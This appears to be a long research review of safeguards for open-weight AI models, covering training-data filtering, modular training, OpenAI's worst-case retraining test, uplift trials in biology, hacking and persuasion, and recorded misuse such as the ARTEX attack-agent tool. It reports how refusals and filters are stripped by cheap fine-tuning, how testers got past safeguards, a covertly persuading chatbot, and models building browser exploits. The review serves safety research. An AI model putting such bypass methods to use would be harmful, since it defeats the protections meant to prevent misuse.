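A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor users, block them or recall the model, so any lasting limit has to be built into the weights. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can remove those refusals cheaply. Researchers have therefore tried to publish models that never learned the dangerous material.

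### Leaving dangerous material out of training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch on the same text, but for some models they removed documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), which is small by current standards.

A program searched every document for terms from a list based on 24,453 documents about sensitive biology. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged, so the researchers kept them. The strict filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. With the milder filter, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage of training and restored those that looked harmless. This second check added less than 1% to the computing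 that training required.

To measure the models' knowledge, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. A model could score 46% without any knowledge of the subject by always choosing the longest of the four answers. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version that never presented the options together. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

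Filtering did not measurably reduce performance on tests of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. But the strict filter also removed many harmless documents, and a working biologist would probably notice gaps that don't show up in the standard tests.

The researchers then tried to undo the filter by training the models further on the kind of text they had removed. Safeguards that developers add after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The filter's effect lasted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not undo the filter either, though it quickly undid a rival safeguard. The Wikipedia result matters because businesses often retrain open-weight models for their own purposes and may weaken a safeguard without meaning to.

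The computing for 10,000 steps costs very little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable text and the skill to use it. O'Brien and colleagues hope that getting the text will be the main obstacle. The biology questions and related data sets cost over $200,000 to create, and dangerous material should be harder to collect. Nobody yet knows how much of it an attacker would need. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the same models and argue that their apparent durability may have little to do with the missing knowledge.

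### Information that arrives later

A model trained without virology material can still use a virology paper that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summaries. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of a chosen subject, prevented this, but every combination of defences failed when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the information.

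They point out that someone who can find a paper with a search engine could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. But a novice might not understand the paper, and the model could explain it. The important question is whether a model ignorant of a field uses new material as badly as an ignorant person does. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues said they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

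Filtering also seems to work only against harms that require specialized knowledge. Other researchers have removed abusive text from training data, but this did not reliably make models harder to turn abusive. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that writing an insult requires no precise facts, while a laboratory procedure depends on details that appear in few documents. If they are right, filtering offers little protection against fraud or harassment.

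### Stronger filters and larger models

Dangerous passages often occur inside useful documents, so throwing out whole documents wastes good text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They found that filtering had a stronger effect on larger models.

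Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of from text. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and tested how well each could predict the effects of mutations. When the models trained without viral proteins were made larger, their predictions improved almost as much as usual for other proteins, but only about 36% as much for viral ones. Most of the lost ability concerned a single family of viruses, the retroviruses. Further training restored the lost performance for about $80 or less, even in the largest model.

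In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by alternating normal training with steps that deliberately made the model worse at medical text. For a billion-parameter model, undoing this took more than 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, the computing needed to undo the training might cost about a thousand dollars, which wouldn't stop a determined group. The extra text could be a bigger obstacle, if suitable text is as scarce as O'Brien and colleagues hope.

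### Putting risky knowledge in a removable part

A filter withholds the same knowledge from vaccine researchers and terrorists. A developer could train a separate model for each kind of user, but training a leading model even once is extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a project of Anthropic and the company AE Studio, proposes a way to get several models from one training run, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules).

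In ordinary training, any text can change any weight, so knowledge about viruses ends up mixed with everything else. GRAM adds small modules, one for each risky subject, beside a much larger core. When the training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, the core learns from it only some of the time, and the other modules stay off. When the text is ordinary, the core always learns from it, and the training program occasionally switches on a random module so that the core works well with or without it. Deleting the virology module after training leaves a model much like one that was never trained on the virology papers.

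The researchers tested modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, so one training run yields 16 possible models. GRAM closely matched filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both methods removed the unwanted subjects more thoroughly in larger models.

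GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training text by subject. They scored each model by how much of an ordinary model's training would have produced the same performance, so a lower score on a forbidden subject is better. GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering 0.85. A filter lets unlabelled virology papers through as ordinary text, whereas in GRAM the virology module seems to absorb most of what they teach. This could be a real advantage, since no developer can label trillions of words perfectly. (A score of 0.60 doesn't mean that the model kept 60% of its virology, because much of the skill of predicting a virology paper is just knowing English.)

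There is less evidence that GRAM's limits last. The researchers tried to restore the deleted knowledge by training the model on about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They describe this as simulating a limited attacker and expect a more persistent one to recover some of the knowledge, as with filtering. They also don't know how the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant would affect the separation.

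For an open-weight release, the developer would delete the risky modules before publishing the model, and could offer the complete version to approved users through its own service. In Anthropic's July 2026 post, Dario Amodei cited this research as one of the methods that might make open-weight models safer. But Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and says it isn't sure it ever will.

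### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer that doubts its safeguards will last can assume that attackers will remove all of them, and measure how dangerous the model would then be. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI examines whether attackers could retrain the model to reach the company's "High" level of danger in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. A model at the "High" level in biology could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

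For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made private versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests and were as good as possible at biology or hacking. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

| Compared with | Biology | Hacking |
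|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, a closed model | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests, worse on the others | No better on any test |
| DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, open-weight models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", and its safety advisers concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was too. Wallace and colleagues therefore considered the added risk small. They probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over the other open-weight models, because they gave none of the others the extra training.

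Wallace and colleagues' estimate of the risk added by gpt-oss depended heavily on timing. SecureBio, a non-profit that ran further biology tests, compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1 but not with Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after it had finished. If OpenAI had published the same weights before any of these three rivals came out, gpt-oss would have been just as capable, but the measured added risk would have been larger. Because small additions can build up over several releases, Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well.

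Comparing the model with a fixed danger level avoids this problem only if outsiders know what the level is. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them, so outsiders can't tell how close gpt-oss came to them.

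The hacking results also became outdated quickly. In August 2025 every model in the study, including o3, failed all the simulated network attacks unless the researchers gave it hints. Less than a year later the open-weight Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network in the British and American institutes' test. The two simulations differed, but a reassuring result from 2025 is weak evidence of what a model released in 2026 can do.

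OpenAI had also tried mild filtering for gpt-oss, removing some hazardous material and using several biology data sets at about half their normal size. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved. O'Brien and colleagues may have had more success because they discarded every flagged document, which is a much stronger measure than halving the data.

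### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Dangerous biology depends on specialised facts that appear in a small share of documents and that most chatbot users never need. A developer can therefore remove a lot of virology from the training data without annoying many customers. However, some of the knowledge needed to make weapons is also needed to make vaccines.

Hacking overlaps with useful work almost completely. A programmer has to find and understand a flaw to repair it, just as an attacker does to exploit it. Hacking also builds on ordinary programming, which is one of the main things people pay for AI to do. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss mostly failed at hacking for reasons that had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up too soon. Fixing those faults to make a better office assistant would also make the model better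 at hacking, even if the developer had removed every document about hacking from the training data.

Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this explanation, since removing hacking material from the training data lowered the model's hacking score only modestly. GRAM's success with cybersecurity is weaker evidence than it looks, because Roland and colleagues used academic papers on the subject and measured how well the model predicted such text, not whether it could break into anything. They acknowledge that cleanly separating wanted from unwanted skills may be impossible where the two overlap heavily.

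### Which protections have evidence behind them

In a review, Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safer. They rate filtering favorably, though the review's two first authors also co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*. The table combines their findings with those of the later experiments.

| Protection | State of the evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Works against specialised knowledge in small models, but costs little to reverse with the right text |
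| Removing knowledge after training | Independent testers have usually reversed it within several hundred steps |
| Modular training | Works in research models of up to 5 billion parameters |
| Worst-case tests before release | Feasible, as gpt-oss showed, but they measure danger without reducing it |
| Hidden marks that identify a model | Can disappear after ordinary changes such as compression |
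| Locking a model to approved hardware | A proposal that needs specialised, secure machines |
| Publishing a model in encrypted form | Practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters |

Filtering also has a practical drawback, because a developer may not discover that its filter failed until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

Developers report using few of these protections. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, and only OpenAI's described tests of a deliberately altered model. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or tracing copies. Some developers may have taken precautions without reporting them, but outsiders can't evaluate those.

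The Chinese developer Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, has since written more detailed guidance with the safety organisation Concordia AI. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend a wider margin of safety for open-weight models than for closed ones. They reason that the same dangerous ability is more likely to lead to misuse when the developer can't step in after release.

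Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers specify the attacker they have in mind, including that person's skills, money and time, before they begin testing. OpenAI described its imagined attacker, which makes it easier to interpret the result and to see what the study left out. METR notes that the study did not cover a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for legitimate research and then publishes the improved weights for anyone to use.

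## Controlled trials of how much AI helps people do harm

OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss measured what the retrained model could do, but not how much it would help other people. Researchers measure that help, called uplift, with controlled trials, a method borrowed from medicine.

### How a trial measures uplift

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people with similar skills and randomly assign each to one of two groups. One group can use AI, while the other has only ordinary tools, usually the internet. If people chose their own group, the most motivated might all choose AI, and a good result could reflect their motivation instead of the AI's help. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so everyone attempts a harmless task that needs similar skills. Someone who doesn't know which group produced each piece of work then marks it. The difference between the two groups'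 success rates estimates *s₁* − *s₀*, the term in brackets in the formula for the harm that access adds.

The estimate of AI's effect is unreliable if hardly anyone succeeds. Suppose 5 of 100 people succeed with the internet and 10 of another 100 succeed with AI. AI seems to have doubled the success rate, but a few lucky people could account for the difference. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 0.7 to 5.6 times the internet group's rate. So AI could have modestly lowered the success rate or raised it fivefold. Scientists call such a result "not statistically significant", which is easy to mistake for evidence that AI made no difference.

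### Novices in a laboratory

RAND, an American research organisation, and OpenAI each published an early trial on biological threats in 2024. Both trials are now mostly of historical interest, because they tested models that are several generations old and their participants did no laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that public trials before theirs had mostly tested written planning and the ability to find information.

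Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation Active Site, ran a trial in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI and was then randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. They had 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who marked the samples didn't know which group each came from.

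| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| What the organisers had assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What outside forecasters had expected | 27% | 12% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI group completed the core tasks 0.79 times as often as the internet group, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher completion rate. The organisers had planned for far more successes, and at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, a trial would need a little over 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

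Results on the smaller steps suggest that AI helped somewhat. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached the stage, and AI users succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had registered in advance. But it makes a very large effect on novices unlikely, at least with the models of mid-2025.

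The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The Forum's members would presumably welcome a finding that AI helped little. However, the organisers registered the main outcome before the work started, and an independent statistician assigned participants at random, which left little room for a funder to influence the result.

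### Novices at a keyboard

Trials done entirely on a computer find much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people without biology training very hard questions and computing tasks related to biological threats. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without AI for two months. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one long task, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

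That interval is far from 1, so chance is a poor explanation. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the largest gain that Zhang and colleagues describe on any single test was about fourfold, so 4.16 is probably not a simple average of the gains. They also report that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, which may make the novices look better than they were. Some of the biology novices also had experience testing language models, so they were not new to AI.

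The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar result for written laboratory plans. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The difference in success rates is still large, but it is smaller than 4.7 times. If, hypothetically, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be one to four, and 4.7 times those odds is a 54% success rate, less than three times as high.

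AI developers run their own trials and describe them in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this contributed to the company's decision to give Claude Opus 4 stricter protections. The finding is fairly credible because a company gains little by exaggerating a danger that makes its own product more expensive to run. But earlier trials of this kind often had only eight to ten participants, so one gifted person could change the average considerably. They also tested one model at a time, whereas a real attacker can check one model's answer against another's.

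Almost 90% of Zhang and colleagues' novice participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite safety filters. Filters have been improving, though. The UK AI Security Institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, but getting past the biology safeguards took its experts 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. The developer of a closed model can therefore reduce its customers' uplift without making the model less capable. A trial with the filters off shows roughly how much help an attacker could get from an open-weight model of the same ability.

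### Why written skill may not reach the bench

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and doing. A novice with correct instructions may still not recognise unhealthy cells or notice that a sample is contaminated. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, presumably because a video shows what a step should look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI grew less convinced that it was useful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

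A beginner also can't easily tell when a model is wrong. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial often gave incorrect answers about which DNA fragments and materials to use. The AI group placed its first orders for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to order the right ones. A trained biologist would have caught many of these errors, so a trial with beginners is weak evidence of how much AI would help one who wanted to cause harm.

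Novices don't get everything they could out of a model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so some novices must have overruled correct answers or asked poor questions. It isn't clear that practice fixes this. The UK AI Security Institute says that novices in its internal laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they used the model more, but it hasn't published the figures, and keener novices may have both used the model more and been more likely to succeed anyway. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success.

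The laboratory trial differed from a real attack in ways that could make its estimate too high or too low. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But the participants had eight weeks and could use AI only during their sessions, while a patient attacker could spend a year on the work and hire help.

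### Software fixes that become attacks

Hacking requires no laboratory work, so once a model has written a working attack, little of the technical work is left for a person to do. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. The developers had published these fixes in the browser's source code but had not yet sent them to users.

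According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, the attacks worked on every release between 17 September and 26 October, and each took the model 12 to 48 hours to develop. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on the victim's computer. All six successful attacks also relied on the same previously unknown flaw, so they are not entirely independent. Mozilla fixed that flaw in the release of 27 October, after the researchers reported it. A similar attempt against Google's Chrome browser failed after the researchers had spent about $100,000.

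Epoch AI's experiment tested the model without a comparison group of people working without AI, so it can't give a figure for uplift. Past attacks provide a rough comparison. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis of 25 flaws that attackers exploited after the fix was public. For 16 of them, a working attack took a month or more to appear, while GLM-5.3 needed two days at most. But skilled researchers built the environment it worked in, and a criminal would still have to find victims and avoid detection, so a real attack would cost more than $1,000.

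Given these results, defenders have much less time than they used to. The Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied were public for a median of 19 days before release. Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly updates. Epoch AI's six releases came out in under six weeks, so the faster schedule was apparently already in force, but it still wasn't fast enough. If a fix is equally likely to become public at any point in a weekly cycle, an attacker who needs 48 hours will be ready before the update about five times in seven, and one who needs 12 hours about 13 times in 14.

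Firefox is also close to the best case for defenders, because it downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating company computers, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of a company's machines and forces a restart only on day 11. Anthropic's closed model Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 21 Windows fixes, at about $2,000 each, and would have finished all eight before any of those computers received the update. Hospital equipment and factory controls can wait much longer for fixes, sometimes because they can't be switched off outside fixed maintenance periods. In November, Google found an AI system that was already using published fixes to attack real websites, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*.

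Anthropic's researchers ran their tests with the safeguards off, but ordinary customers would have met filters. Users of GLM-5.3 can remove its filters, so the release of an open-weight model with this skill matters even if a closed model had it first. Defenders can respond by installing fixes sooner after they are published, which depends more on organisation than on AI. Software companies could do much of this before the argument about access is settled.

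### Persuasion in an experiment and in daily life

Researchers who study persuasion usually compare an AI system with a human persuader, or with a chatbot that isn't trying to persuade. Their results therefore show how well AI persuades, and only indirectly how much it would help someone mislead others.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the political experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a written conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated the policy again. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. Conversations with AI moved opinion about 13 points more than conversations about something else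 did.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead seems to come mostly from how much it writes. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people's views shifted, whether or not the claims were true, and people were poor at noticing false ones. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuading people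 with reasons they can inspect from manipulating them by deceit, but this distinction is hard to apply when people can't tell which reasons are false.

AI also persuaded people to act. In the last experiment, each participant could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had run campaigns for the charity raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, while AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's persuasion benefited a charity here, so a persuasive model isn't harmful in itself.

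But the effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to give.

Outside an experiment, the greater difficulty is getting people to listen. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants to have conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two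 groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views differ), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects equal shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because people can't be forced to sit through a chatbot's argument.

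The contrast doesn't show that covert persuasion is harmless or that open persuasion is dangerous. The covert chatbot could argue only when economic policy came up, so its effect may have been small more because it had few chances to persuade than because its arguments were weak. A chatbot that brought up politics itself would have more chances, but its users might notice and leave. Even a one-point effect can matter, since among ten million users it would amount to 100,000 people. The 21-point effect probably shrinks with time. If it faded as fast as the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, only about three points would remain after most of a year.

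Covert and open persuasion also require different kinds of access. Only someone who runs a chatbot can secretly set it up to promote a view, so the danger of large-scale covert persuasion comes mainly from companies with many users, or from governments that can pressure them. Wider access to model weights adds little to this danger, since a newcomer would still have to attract an audience. Anyone with access to a capable model can attempt open persuasion, including fraudsters and small charities. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap AI persuasion could help grassroots campaigns or concentrate influence among the companies that decide which views their models can be used to promote.

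Some models are also more persuasive than others. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. A developer's training choices may affect how persuasive its model is, though the experiment can't show which choices do.

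Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that such strong results should have visibly affected real politics by now, and finds no sign that they have. This is evidence against very large effects, since campaigns have a strong incentive to use methods that work. It is weaker evidence against small effects, because a shift of one or two percentage points would be hard to separate from everything else that influences an election.

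### How the three fields compare

| Field | Result | What remains difficult for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Biology in a laboratory | No clear uplift for novices, though a moderate effect is possible | Practical skill, equipment and materials |
| Biology on a computer | Roughly fourfold improvement for novices | Turning a written plan into practice |
| Hacking | Working attacks in two days or less, with no human comparison group | Finding victims and avoiding detection |
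| Open persuasion | A shift of about 13 to 21 points, by different measures | Getting people to listen, and making the effect last |
| Covert persuasion | A shift of about 1 point | Attracting users and finding chances to argue |

The evidence that a model can replace scarce human skill is strongest for hacking, where the model's output is the attack. The British and American institutes' tests of Kimi K3 on simulated networks support this. In biology and persuasion, the model produces text, and somebody then has to carry out the instructions or be convinced by the argument. High scores on written tests are therefore a better guide to danger in hacking than in the other two fields. But a small uplift in biology could matter more than a large one in persuasion, because the fields differ in how much damage one success can do. No trial measures that damage, which is *d* in the formula.

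### How soon the results go out of date

A finding that AI doesn't help holds only for the models in the trial. Hong and colleagues' participants finished in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. With a capability lag of six to eight months, open-weight models would have caught up with the tested models around the time of publication. In summer 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute, models first did better than experts at diagnosing laboratory problems from photographs, a skill that might supply some of the tacit knowledge novices lack. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

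Positive findings last longer than negative ones because later models will generally be at least as capable, but the details of those findings still change quickly. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.5, from November 2025, triggered 2 of 18 known Firefox flaws using only the published fixes. Mythos Preview, announced five months later, triggered 14 and turned 8 of them into working attacks. Defenders can also make a positive result obsolete, as Mozilla did when it fixed the flaw that all six of GLM-5.3's attacks needed.

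Results on persuasion may go out of date more slowly than the models improve. Tadepalli describes a 2025 review of seven studies in which AI was about as persuasive as people on average, and a year later AI was beating champion debaters. But people have no more time for political arguments than before, and a better model doesn't change that unless they choose to spend more time talking to it.

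## Recorded misuse of AI systems in the world

Evidence of how many people want to use AI to do harm, and how often they succeed, comes from companies, governments, hotlines and security researchers, each of which sees only part of the misuse. Controlled trials show only how much a model could help someone who wanted to do harm.

### What each kind of record leaves out

| Source | What it covers | What it misses |
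|---|---|---|
| Developers' threat reports | Abuse that a company detects on its own service | Abusers it didn't catch, and everyone using another model |
| Government warnings | Attacks that victims report or agencies discover | Often the number of attacks and the names of the victims |
| Breach reports to regulators | Data thefts that companies disclose | Usually, whether the attackers used AI |
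| Hotline data | Illegal images that the public reports or analysts find | Images in private chats and on personal devices |
| Internet scans | Computers that answer requests from strangers | Models on private machines, and what people do with any of them |

Companies that host models have the most detailed evidence, because they can read what their customers ask for. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. Automated checks and the company's investigators had found the accounts. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI to make attack tools such as malware.

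Anthropic's ban data covers only the abusers it caught, so the most careful attackers are missing. The number of bans can rise because more people are abusing the service or because the company has become better at noticing them. Some users who look suspicious are innocent. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how the safeguards on closed models, including Claude, blocked Hugging Face's staff while they were investigating the July break-in.

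A company also can't see what happens on its rivals' services. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. Chris Krebs, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, said that this was only one model and that people were probably abusing the rest in similar ways, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025).

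Nobody has comparable records for open-weight models, because requests to a downloaded copy never reach the developer. Suppose 1,000 attackers use a closed service that catches 800 of them, while 5,000 others run a downloaded model. The published record would show 800 abusers of the closed model and none of the open one, even though five times as many attackers used the open one. A count of bans therefore can't show which kind of release is more dangerous.

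### ARTEX

In July 2026 a programmer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents to break into computer systems. Companies often pay specialists to attack their systems and find weak points, and Autumn-27 said the program was for authorised tests of this kind. ARTEX contains no AI model, so the user connects it to one, such as DeepSeek, Claude or GPT, and describes a goal in ordinary language. The agents then plan the steps and carry them out.

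Criminals and other hackers were using ARTEX by August, according to an FBI alert of 13 November that JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces. In some attacks, they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions. The FBI also warned that people with very little technical skill could now run several complicated attacks at once.

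Autumn-27 took the program down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but other people had already copied and adapted it, and a commercial version was available. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Hacker News, counts 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible from the internet at some point between June and late November. Of these, 7,596 (about 90%) first appeared after Autumn-27 withdrew the program. Some panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so this isn't a count of attackers. The count also depends heavily on the method, since the FBI's alert cited only about 1,600 exposed panels for early November.

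ARTEX is a clear example of a maker losing control, and it took less than three months. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Autumn-27 denied responsibility for crimes committed with the program. But ARTEX is ordinary software, which people can copy as easily as they copied PGP. It is weaker evidence that developers of hosted models lose control, because they can still refuse to serve the agents.

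### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC blamed programs like ARTEX, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Such programs work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run.

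The NCSC also said that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents exploited only known weaknesses and used hacking tools that a typical attacker could already get. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* gives leaked passwords and badly configured systems as typical weaknesses. The attacks are also easy to detect because they produce a lot of suspicious traffic, at least until someone designs a stealthier program.

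Companies in Japan reported 2,094 cases of unauthorised access to personal information between 1 April and 16 October, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). September had 303 cases, about ten a day, and the first 16 days of October had 830, about 52 a day.

The Japanese total leaves out financial and telecommunications companies, so the real number of cases is higher. The number of people affected, 260 million, is about twice Japan's population because it counts many people more than once. It is also a poor measure of the damage. Jiji Press' *Japan Firms Increasingly Targeted by Cyberattacks* reports that in one breach, which exposed 948,498 members of a survey website, thieves exchanged members' reward points worth 2.86 million yen for gift codes. That is about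 three yen per person exposed, though criminals may still use the stolen names and telephone numbers for fraud.

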